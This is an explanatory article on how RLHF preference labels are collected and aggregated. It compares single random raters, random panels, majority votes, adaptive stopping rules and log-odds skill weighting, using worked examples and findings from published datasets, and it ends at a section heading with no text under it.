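# When equal weighting or random selection of raters makes preference labels less accurate

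## Preference labels, the people who give them, and what counts as a correct label

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI language models often collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels for a single dataset, then train their models to produce the kind of response that raters prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that has to pass a test, developers can often do without human opinions, but no such check can settle whether a story is engaging or a refusal is tactful. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge responses, even with the strongest models available to them.

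Raters are the people, or the models standing in for them, who judge each pair. They often disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that two raters who judged the same pair of summaries picked different winners 28% of the time. So someone has to decide who judges each pair and how much each judgment counts. Drawing raters at random and giving every vote the same weight can both make the labels less accurate, even though they look fair, because they ignore that some raters are right more often than others. How much accuracy is lost depends first on what "right" means for the pair being judged.

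### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user asks for the highest safe daily dose of a common painkiller, and a developer samples two responses from a model. Response A gives the correct limit in one dry sentence. Response B is friendly and well laid out but gives double the correct limit. The prompt and its two responses make up one comparison. A rater reads both responses and votes for one. If several raters vote, the developer combines their votes by some rule. The developer then records the result, "A is better" or "B is better", as the preference label.

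Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned such labels into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and much later work builds on their recipe. Their raters saw between four and nine responses to a prompt at once and ranked them, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time: a ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI then used the labels to train a reward model, which is a language model rebuilt to put out a single number, a score, for a prompt and a response. For each comparison, training tries to shrink the quantity

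loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_w is the score of the response that won and r_l is the score of the one that lost. The function σ converts the difference r_w − r_l into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would pick the winner. Suppose that early in training the reward model gives high scores to friendly formatting, so that A gets 0.2 and B gets 1.0. If the label is "A", the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17, and the next training step raises A's score and lowers B's. If the label is "B", the wrong label, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37, and the training step raises B's score further above A's.

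In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to write responses that earn high scores. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Raters' votes therefore affect the finished model only through the reward model's scores. Because the reward model is fit to all its labels at once, a wrong label on one comparison counteracts correct labels on similar ones. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, which still come from raters' votes.

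The rater is less and less often a person. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified only a small "gold" set, under rules that required a search engine for any fact-checking and forbade full reliance on a language model. A group of language models then judged a larger "silver" set, with similar human-judged comparisons in their prompts as examples, and automatic filters extended the method to 26 million pairs. The choice of raters still matters when the raters are models. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three open-weight models judge comparisons from MultiPref, a public dataset in which both crowdworkers and subject experts had voted. All three models agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. Jha could not explain why. A developer who replaces people with models may therefore favor one group's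 judgments over another's without noticing.

### Five ways to settle a comparison

A rater's competence is the probability that their vote is correct, and label accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. The schemes are easy to compare with a small pool of five raters, two with competence 0.9 and three with competence 0.6. Their errors are independent, so one rater's error on a comparison doesn't change the probability that another rater will get it wrong. Suppose the two strong raters pick A, the correct painkiller answer, and the three weaker raters pick B.

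Under a *random single rater* scheme, the developer picks one of the five raters with equal probability and uses that rater's vote as the label, so A wins with probability 2/5. Under a *random panel* scheme, the developer picks several raters with equal probability and uses their majority vote. With a panel of three, A wins only if the panel includes both strong raters, which happens in 3 of the 10 possible panels. Under an *equal-weight majority* scheme, all five votes count equally, and B wins three to two.

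A *weighted majority* gives raters different weights. If each strong rater's vote counts 3 and each of the others counts 1, A wins by six to three. These weights are only illustrative, and choosing good ones is a separate problem. The developer could instead let the *best rater decide* alone. Either of the two strong raters qualifies here, and both choose A.

This single vote was chosen to make equal weighting and random selection look bad, but it's just as easy to choose one that favors them. If only the rater the developer trusts most makes a mistake, relying on that rater gives the wrong label, B, while the equal-weight majority chooses the right answer by four to one. Judging which scheme is more accurate requires comparing the share of labels each gets right over many comparisons.

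Choosing a single rater at random is close to ordinary practice, because most projects can't afford more than one vote per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models, uses MultiPref, a dataset with four votes on each comparison. For training, it keeps one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". For testing, it uses the majority of the four.

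### What a label is supposed to match

We can't say how accurate any of these schemes is until we define a correct label. The definition seems obvious in the painkiller example, but it usually isn't. As early as 2019, Ziegler and colleagues warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two responses were similar.

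A label's target is what the label should match, which can be a fact, the opinion of some population, or the developer's own standard. Competence is always relative to a target, so the same person can be a strong rater for one target and a weak rater for another. A pharmacist who nearly always knows the right dose might do no better than chance when the target is a developer's rule that the model should never state doses and should send people to a professional.

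In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. The technical literature tends to conflate them. Each role has its own way of choosing raters and combining their votes.

In the extension role, raters stand in for a developer who doesn't have time to judge every comparison. A correct label is the one the developer would have given. It therefore makes sense to hire people who think like the developer, test them on comparisons the developer has already answered, and drop those whose answers differ too often. Disagreement among raters is noise, so the label usually needs to record only the winner. If the developer checks a label and disagrees with it, the label is wrong and the developer can overrule it.

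Raters in the evidence role know something the developer doesn't. Coyne's example is whether a model has a medication dose right. A pharmacist's vote on this is better evidence than a layman's, so the developer should want raters with medical knowledge and may turn away people without it. Giving the two votes equal weight would discard information. A yes-or-no label is fine because there is one true answer for the votes to converge on.

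Evidence can also be about what people think. If the question is whether most people in a community would find a joke offensive, the developer is trying to measure the community's opinion. A representative sample is the natural source, though a few people who know the community's views thoroughly might do as well. The label should record the share of votes on each side, because recording a 60–40 split as a plain win omits the size of the majority.

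Under the authority role, raters' votes are decisions rather than reports. Raters act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the developer has reason to follow the outcome because of who voted, even when it thinks they chose badly. Their authority comes from being a random or representative selection of the public and from the developer's consent to be bound. Raters' skill and tests of their agreement with the developer have no obvious role in giving them this authority. Majority rule is the usual default, though Coyne thinks it needs a moral argument of its own.

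*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes a value question in which a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One response offers the comfort of faith, and the other gives the secular reassurance that healing takes time. If the raters extend the developer's judgment, the correct label is whichever response fits the tone the company wants. If they are evidence about a population, the correct label is the share of people who prefer each response, perhaps country by country. If they have authority, the correct label is whatever a representative panel chooses, and the company complies. None of these versions has an expert like the pharmacist. It would be odd to say that a bishop has competence 0.9 on whether a grieving person should be offered religious comfort, though a rater could be unusually good at guessing what the public prefers.

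Another possible standard for a correct label is which reply would give more comfort to the person who typed the prompt. Even in this case, that question has a factual answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to infer the user's intent as best they could, but acknowledged that raters who see only the prompt may get it wrong. A churchgoing rater and a secular one may honestly make opposite guesses about the same user.

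Coyne grants no authority to a single rater, which matters for schemes that choose raters at random. He writes that people tend to recoil from the thought that one randomly chosen individual might have authority over them, and accept it more easily from a randomly chosen and representative group. If that's right, a random panel has a claim to legitimacy on any one comparison that a single random rater lacks, even if everyone has an equal chance of being drawn under both schemes. Someone might answer that a lottery repeated over 100,000 comparisons gives every group its proportionate share of the decisions. Coyne doesn't address that reply. I think it would be the best case for using single random raters if raters were drawn from the public by lot, but they almost never are.

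Real comparisons often mix targets. The painkiller responses differ in a fact (the dose) and also in tone, where the company may simply have a house style. Coyne advises splitting such judgments and collecting votes on each part separately, from raters suited to it. Raters are commonly asked one broad question instead. InstructGPT's raters were told to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He suspects that this confusion causes some of the disagreement among raters, which is plausible but untested in the work discussed here.

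### How published datasets choose raters and combine votes

Five datasets give a fair idea of the range. The two older ones are InstructGPT and the "helpful and harmless" (HH) data, collected at Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The newer ones are HelpSteer3-Preference, the Community Alignment data that Zhang and colleagues released, and the test set of *MER 2026* (2026), an emotion recognition challenge in which raters pick the better of two descriptions of a video. One row reports agreement as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

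| Dataset | Who the raters were | Raters per comparison | How votes became a label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history), Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors who did well on a screening test | Mostly one | The single vote stands | 72.6% between raters |
| HH, 2022 (history), Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, assessed mainly on the quality of their dialogues | One | The single vote stands | About 63% between raters and researchers |
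| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025, Wang and colleagues | Over 6,400 people hired through two vendors, with degrees, work experience or fluency for specialist subjects | Three to five | Average of the three closest votes; badly split comparisons dropped | Weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering |
| Community Alignment, 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 people in five countries, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | Votes stay separate | Disagreement kept as data |
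| MER 2026 test set, *MER 2026* | Five people who passed a qualification test | Three, drawn at random | Only items with consensus kept | Consensus on 380 of 1,000 items |

The figures in the agreement column are not directly comparable. The raters answered different questions on different scales, and some figures cover only the comparisons that remained after the developers discarded others.

The ones in the third column are due to cost. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons got a single rater for this reason. A fixed budget can buy either many comparisons with one vote each or fewer comparisons with several votes each. MER 2026 comes with a training set of each kind, one with 574 items that have majority labels and one with 2,096 items that have a single vote each.

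Collecting one vote per comparison is also not quite the same as choosing a single rater at random, which gives every rater an equal chance. In the HH project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. When each comparison goes to whoever is working, raters are weighted by the hours they work, not by skill or any idea of fairness.

None of the five projects gave more weight to votes from proven raters. They assessed skill only when hiring, with a pass-or-fail test. HelpSteer3-Preference then also discards the votes furthest from the rest, which gives them a weight of zero because they disagree. The outlying vote is often wrong, but sometimes it comes from the only rater who checked a fact, such as a drug dose.

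### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most of these projects report how often raters agree, and readers tend to take the figure as a measure of quality. Under strict conditions it can be turned into one. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer, and two raters with the same competence p make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 73%, about the InstructGPT figure, gives p = 0.84. On this reading, the raters were considerably more accurate than their agreement rate suggests, because two raters disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

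Other explanations fit 73% agreement equally well. The equation has a second solution at p = 0.16, for raters who are usually wrong. That seems implausible for a whole workforce, but *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) points out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to a two-way question agree perfectly. A more realistic case is two raters who are fooled by the same polished responses. If both are wrong on 20% of comparisons, both are right on 53%, and they disagree on the rest, they agree 73% of the time but have an average competence of 66.5%.

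The same agreement rate can arise when nobody makes errors. If 84% of the population sincerely prefers the secular reply to the grieving user and 16% sincerely prefers the religious one, two people drawn at random will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73%. In this case, 0.84 is the size of the majority rather than the raters' competence.

The rate at which raters agree sets an upper limit on their accuracy, but no lower limit. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that one rater being right never makes it less likely that another is right. If each rater is right with probability p, this assumption means that both are right with probability at least p². Two raters who are both right must agree, so the agreement rate is also at least p². p therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, which is about 85% when raters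 agree 73% of the time. The same limit applies to the average accuracy of a large pool of raters.

The average agreement rate also hides differences in accuracy between raters. In the five-rater pool, the two strong raters agree with each other 82% of the time, a strong and a weak rater 58%, and two weak raters 52%. The mean over all ten pairs is 58.6%, from which the formula gives a competence of 0.71. That is very close to the true average of 0.72, but it doesn't show that two of the five raters are right 90% of the time.

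The rater accuracy implied by the 63% from the HH data depends on the target. If the target is the researchers' own judgment, the raters' votes are 63% accurate. If the target is some fact, and researchers and raters are equally fallible and independent, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%. If the researchers are instead right 90% of the time, it gives 66%. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so there is no official answer about which of these numbers is the accuracy.

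Developers can also raise agreement by filtering votes after collecting them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, reports a kappa of 0.489 on the raw votes. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the developers kept only the three most similar votes per comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons where even those three were far apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also left out comparisons that averaged to a tie. These increases came from removing votes and comparisons, not from any improvement in the raters' judgment. The filtering may well make better training data, since the dropped comparisons were probably the least clear.

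The clearest evidence that unanimous raters can be wrong comes from MultiPref. Each of its 10,461 comparisons has votes from two experts and two crowdworkers, and the two experts disagree with each other half the time. Jha selected the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. These were the easier comparisons, yet the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. If those comparisons had correct answers, one group was wrong each time, so the two groups' error rates across the 2,885 comparisons must add up to at least 9.2%.

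Raters don't reliably agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called a response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. A rater's preference can also depend on the format of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had students judge 720 HH items both by picking the better response and by scoring each response on its own. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct pick 60% of the time, with "no preference" as a third option.

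Close calls also make it harder to use agreement to identify bad raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows that when most comparisons could go either way, the votes of careful and careless raters look statistically similar, so a developer needs many checked comparisons to tell them apart.

A gold question, which is a comparison whose answer the developer already knows, measures accuracy directly because it scores a vote against the target rather than against another vote. For the painkiller question, the developer can find the answer in a pharmacology reference. For the quality of a summary, the answer has to come from the researchers. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%, but the discussion may have increased their agreement without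 making them better at identifying the better summary.

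## One randomly chosen rater compared with a majority vote

Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer and that the developer has used gold questions to measure each rater's competence, meaning how often the rater finds that answer. If one rater, chosen at random with equal chances, decides each label, label accuracy is the average of the raters' competences. For the five-rater pool, that is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 72%. Tilley (2014) gives the short proof in *N Angry Men*, a dissertation on the mathematics of juries. The result holds even if raters copy each other or share every misconception, because only one vote per comparison counts.

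Giving each rater an equal chance of being chosen affects accuracy. When raters choose their own workload, labels from the same pool are 81% accurate if the two strong raters do 70% of the comparisons, and 63% accurate if they do 10%.

### Condorcet's theorem, and raters who differ

The classic argument for taking a majority vote instead comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) lists his assumptions. Exactly one of two options is correct, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one. Voters err independently, they all have the same probability p of being correct, and the option with more votes wins. If p is above one half and below 1, adding two voters to an odd-sized group always makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches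 100% as the group grows. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of three raters is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Real raters aren't equally good. Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, dropped that assumption. They proved that if every rater's competence is above one half and errors are independent, the majority of an odd group of three or more is right more often than a member drawn at random. The margin can be large. In the five-rater pool, the majority is right in any of these cases:

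- both strong raters are right, and so is at least one weak rater: 0.81 × 0.936 = 75.8%
- one strong rater is right, and so are at least two weak ones: 0.18 × 0.648 = 11.7%
- both strong raters are wrong and all three weak ones are right: 0.01 × 0.216 = 0.2%

That adds up to 87.7%, almost 16 percentage points better than one random rater.

### Why a larger random panel is never worse

Few developers can afford to have the whole pool vote on every item, but they might pay for a few randomly chosen raters. Ben-Yashar and Paroush showed that a random panel of three or any larger odd size is also more accurate than a random single rater. Berend and Sapir (2005), in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, then worked out how accuracy changes with panel size, assuming that errors are independent, each rater is right at least half the time, and a coin toss settles ties in even-sized panels. Going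 from an odd size to the next even size doesn't change accuracy, while going from an even size to the next odd size raises it unless every rater is purely guessing, in which case it stays at one half.

The proof takes several pages of algebra, but the idea is easier to see if we start with the larger panel and discard one vote at random. The remaining raters form a random panel with one fewer member.

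If one of four votes is discarded at random, a side that led 4–0 or 3–1 still wins. If the split was 2–2, the discarded vote is equally likely to come from either side, so the result is the same as breaking the tie with a coin flip. The majority of the three remaining votes is therefore as accurate as the majority of all four with ties broken by a coin flip. This half of the theorem requires only that the discarded vote be chosen at random, whether or not the raters are competent or independent.

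Discarding one of five votes at random doesn't change the outcome of a 5–0 or 4–1 result. A 3–2 result becomes a tie if the discarded vote came from the winning side, which happens three times in five, and the coin flip that breaks the tie picks the other side half the time. The smaller panel therefore reverses 30% of 3–2 results. When every rater's competence is at least one half, these reversals spoil at least as many labels as they correct, because right 3–2 results are at least as common as wrong ones. Changing one vote from right to wrong in any pattern with three right votes produces a pattern that is no more probable than the original.

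In the five-rater pool, the full panel is right by 3–2 on 31.3% of comparisons and wrong by 3–2 on 10.8%. Discarding one vote at random lowers accuracy by 0.3 × (31.3 − 10.8), or about 6.2 points, so four random raters are right 81.5% of the time. By the first argument, three random raters are equally accurate. Of the ten possible panels of three, three contain both strong raters and are right 91.8% of the time, six contain one strong rater and are right 79.2% of the time, and the one with three weak raters is right 64.8% of the time, which also averages to 81.5%.

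Adding a second vote to every comparison does not improve accuracy if a coin toss settles disagreements. Two random raters and a coin are right 72% of the time, the same as one random rater. Dropping the comparisons on which they disagree gives labels that are 87.5% accurate, but discards 41% of the comparisons.

### What each added vote is worth

From one random rater to three, accuracy in the five-rater pool rises by 9.5 points. From three to five it rises by 6.2. There is a simple formula behind this pattern when all raters have the same competence p. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out in its proof of Condorcet's theorem, two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier votes were split by a single vote. They help if the majority was wrong by one and both newcomers are right, and they hurt if it was right by one and both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability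 from the first gives the gain from adding two votes to 2n + 1, which Tilley derives by another route:

gain = C(2n+1, n+1) × (2p − 1) × (p(1 − p))^(n+1)

C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose which n + 1 of the 2n + 1 raters are on the winning side. For a large pool with average competence p = 0.72, random panels of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 are right 72.0%, 80.9%, 86.2%, 89.8%, 92.4% and 94.2% of the time. Each added pair of votes improves accuracy by less than 4p(1 − p) times as much as the previous pair did, and here that multiplier is about 0.81. With raters at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.36, and votes beyond the fifth add little. With raters at 0.55, each pair adds only a little, but the multiplier is 0.99, so the gains continue over a very large number of votes.

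The comparison so far assumes that a rater's competence doesn't depend on how much time they get. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, consider a fixed amount of time that one voter can use alone or several can share. In their simplest model, competence starts at 50% and rises linearly with time. If one rater reaches 80% in half an hour, three raters with ten minutes each reach 60%, and their majority is right only 64.8% of the time. One voter beats three in this model unless members of the group learn more than twice as fast as the single voter, or there is enough time for everyone to reach 100%.

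The straight line probably underestimates the group's accuracy when raters compare two responses, because a rater may learn most of what matters from the first reading and much less from the next twenty minutes. Three hurried raters each need a competence of only about 71% to match one careful rater at 80%. Still, a developer who gets three votes by cutting the time for each could easily end up with worse labels.

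### The majority can lose to its best member

Ben-Yashar and Paroush compared the majority with a randomly chosen member. Their result doesn't mean that the majority beats every member. Berend and Sapir repeat a counterexample in which three members have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 70% for a random member and 90% for the best member.

The majority differs from the best rater only when both of the other raters vote against them. The best rater is right but outvoted on 14.4% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4), and wrong but corrected by the other two on 3.6% (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the majority's accuracy is 10.8 percentage points lower than the best rater's. With a smaller gap in competence, such as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than its best member.

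The majority vote of all five raters is also less accurate than either strong rater alone, at 87.7% against 90%. Adding raters can even make a particular panel worse: two strong raters and one weak one reach 91.8%, but adding the other two weak raters lowers that to 87.7%. This doesn't contradict Berend and Sapir, because their smaller panel is chosen at random, and a random panel of three usually doesn't include both strong raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also distinguishes between adding voters to an existing panel and drawing a new, larger panel from the whole population, and only the second reliably helps when voters differ.

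Under these assumptions, there is good reason to prefer a random panel to a random rater, but neither method uses information about the raters' skill. A developer who knows which raters are strong can do better than either method by giving their votes more weight or by asking only them.

### Comparisons that most raters get wrong

When each rater is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than one randomly chosen rater, because it amplifies the raters' tendency toward the wrong answer. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 31.7%. In the argument from discarded votes, wrong 3–2 results are now more common than right ones, so discarding a vote corrects more labels than it spoils. Tilley proves that a majority vote is worse for any odd number of raters from three up, even if their competences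 differ, as long as all are below one half.

When some raters have competence above one half and others below, a majority vote can be less accurate than a randomly chosen rater. Owen and colleagues give the example of competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time because the two poor raters often outvote the perfect one. Tilley describes a condition, due to Philip Boland, under which the majority of an odd group of N beats a random member: the average competence must be at least 1/2 + 1/(2N). For five raters, the required average is 0.6, which allows some individual raters to be below one half.

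The example is also an exception to Arrhenius and Markström's claim that, for any average accuracy above one half, a majority vote of unequal raters is right at least as often as one of equal raters with the same average. The claim holds for the five-rater pool, which is right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for five raters at 0.72. It fails for Owen and colleagues' three raters, because three raters at 0.52 would be right more often, 53% of the time.

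A whole workforce is unlikely to have competence below one half, but good raters could plausibly fall below it on some comparisons, such as those where the wrong response looks better. Suppose that all raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons and 30% of the time on the misleading fifth, with independent errors within each kind. Their overall competence is 78%, well above one half. If their errors were independent across all comparisons, a majority of five would be right 92.6% of the time, but it is actually right 82.6% of the time. On the misleading comparisons, replacing one random rater with a majority of five lowers accuracy from 30% to 16%.

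Adding more raters doesn't fix this. A majority vote of seven is right 82.3% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of five. A very large panel would be right 80% of the time, because it would get every ordinary comparison right and every misleading one wrong. If more than about 40% of the comparisons were misleading, one random rater would be more accurate overall than a majority of five.

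According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups keep improving if competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below by that amount. The example doesn't meet this condition, because raters have competence 0.3 on a fifth of the comparisons and 0.7 on none. Even when the condition holds, accuracy levels off at the share of comparisons on which competence is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. A developer can't work out those shares from overall competence scores, and would have to look at how many raters get each gold question right.

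### Asking for more votes only when the first ones disagree

If the first two of three raters agree, the third can't change the label, so always collecting three votes is wasteful. In the five-rater pool, two random raters agree 58.6% of the time. A developer who asks for a third vote only when the first two disagree therefore needs 2.41 votes per comparison on average instead of 3, and gets the same labels.

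The developer can also use the saved votes on comparisons that are still in doubt. Suppose raters vote one at a time in random order until one option is ahead by two votes or all five have voted. This takes 3.00 votes per comparison on average, the same as a fixed panel of three, but accuracy rises from 81.5% to 85.6%. When the first two raters agree, voting stops, and they are right 87.5% of the time. When they disagree, a single tie-breaking vote would give the right label 73% of the time, compared with 83% under this rule.

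| Scheme in the five-rater pool | Average votes per comparison | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random single rater | 1 | 72.0% |
| Up to three, stopping when two agree | 2.41 | 81.5% |
| Random panel of three | 3 | 81.5% |
| Up to five, stopping at a lead of two | 3.00 | 85.6% |
| Up to five, stopping when three agree | 3.87 | 87.7% |
| All five | 5 | 87.7% |

With a large pool, the developer can keep collecting votes past five until one option leads by k votes. Accuracy is then 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), a formula from the gambler's ruin problem. At an average competence of p = 0.72, a lead of three gives 94.4% accuracy and takes about six votes on average. A fixed panel needs eleven votes to come close. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same rule to repeated answers from a language model. There, the lead required for a given chance of finishing the whole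 task grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Some preference datasets already work in roughly this way. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had three raters score each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale and recruited two more if the scores were more than two points apart. Responses averaged 3.41 raters, so about one in five needed the extra two if every response got either three or five. The researchers then kept only the three closest scores, as in the later HelpSteer datasets. In a plain vote between two options, this rule would be the same as taking the majority, but with scores it can drop a rater who sided with the majority and only gave a more extreme rating.

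*How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) presents a more elaborate stopping rule, developed with data from Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. After t votes, the developer stops if one option leads the other by at least C√t − εt. The first term guards against leads produced by chance, which are typically about √t when raters are evenly divided. The second term lets the developer stop on close comparisons without a clear winner. Without it, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two options' vote shares, so a 55–45 split takes about 36 times as many votes as an 80–20 split. On a public set of 800 language questions with ten votes each, the rule used about six votes per question and had about the same error rate as a majority of all ten, roughly 11%.

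In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) report savings on a similar scale for image labels. They estimated in advance which repeat votes were likely to be unnecessary and skipped more than 35% of them, while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The 99.9% figure measures agreement with the majority of the full set of votes, so a label counts as preserved even if that majority was wrong.

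Adaptive schemes have the same weakness as any majority vote on misleading comparisons. If raters are right only 30% of the time, the first two agree on the wrong answer 49% of the time, and a developer who stops there gets no sign of the error. When the first two disagree, each further vote is still more likely to favor the wrong response. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by defining the correct answer as the one most raters would give. That definition works for learning what the crowd prefers, but not for settling factual questions such as the safe dose of a painkiller.

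## Equal votes compared with votes weighted by skill

If the developer knows every rater's competence exactly, a simple formula gives the most accurate way to combine their votes. Measuring competence is a separate problem, with errors of its own. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, found the formula independently. Shapley and Grofman later learned that the same result already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory.

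### Where the weights come from

As in Condorcet's theorem, the two answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand and raters err independently, but here some raters can be more accurate than others. Each rater's accuracy must also be the same whether the correct answer is A or B.

In the painkiller vote, the two strong raters of the five-rater pool picked A and the three weak ones picked B. If A is correct, the strong raters were both right and the weak ones all wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0518. If B is correct, the probability of the same votes is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0022. The first probability is 24 times the second, and A and B were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule, the odds are 24 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 96%. The developer should record A, even though most of the raters chose B.

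The same calculation works for any votes. Each rater who picks A multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p), and each rater who picks B divides them by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the side with the larger total wins. This is the log-odds weight.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives a short proof that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate than the log-odds rule. Any set of votes can occur when A is correct or when B is correct, and the label the developer records will be right in only one of those cases. The log-odds rule always picks the more probable case, so no other rule is more likely to be right on any set of votes, and therefore none is more accurate overall.

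| Competence | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | 1.73 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19.00 | 2.94 |

These are natural logarithms, but any base will do, because changing it multiplies all the weights by the same number. (Shapley and Grofman print 0.954 for a competence of 0.9. That is the base-10 figure, although they label it as natural.)

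Log-odds weights rise steeply as a rater's accuracy approaches 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about as much weight as going from 0.50 to 0.68. A more obvious scheme would weight raters by how far they beat chance, so that a rater at 0.9 gets 0.4 and a rater at 0.6 gets 0.1. Under that scheme, five raters at 0.6 who agree would outvote one rater at 0.9, whereas under log-odds weights it would take six.

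A rater's weight depends only on that rater's own competence, which Shapley and Grofman found quite counterintuitive. The developer can therefore calculate it once and use it in every panel. The rater's influence still depends on the other raters' weights, so a rater with a weight of 0.85 can decide every vote in one panel but have no effect on the results in another.

The formula is also the inverse of the function σ that turns the difference between two reward model scores into a probability. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, point out this connection and propose the same weights for combining answers from several language models.

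If one answer is more likely to be better before any votes are counted, the developer adds the logarithm of its prior odds to that answer's weighted vote total. For example, if the newer of two models gives the better response 70% of the time, that knowledge counts as much as one extra vote for its response from a rater with competence 0.7.

### Raters who are usually wrong

A rater with a competence of 0.5 does no better than chance and gets no weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative. For a competence of 0.3 it is −0.85, so a vote for A counts as 0.85 for B. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, a paper on models that judge responses, Li (2026) notes that a judge that is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, once the developer flips the first judge's votes.

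Ai and colleagues suggest excluding raters who do worse than chance instead of reversing their votes. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, thinks reversing votes could be problematic in real life, and instead gives every voter a weight of at least one.

Flipping a rater's votes also carries a practical risk with preference labels. Someone who gets 70% of gold questions wrong has probably misread the instructions or mixed up the two buttons, and may notice at any time. If that rater's accuracy rises to 70% and the developer keeps flipping the votes, the flipped votes will be right only 30% of the time, so it seems wiser to talk to the rater.

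### The five-rater pool

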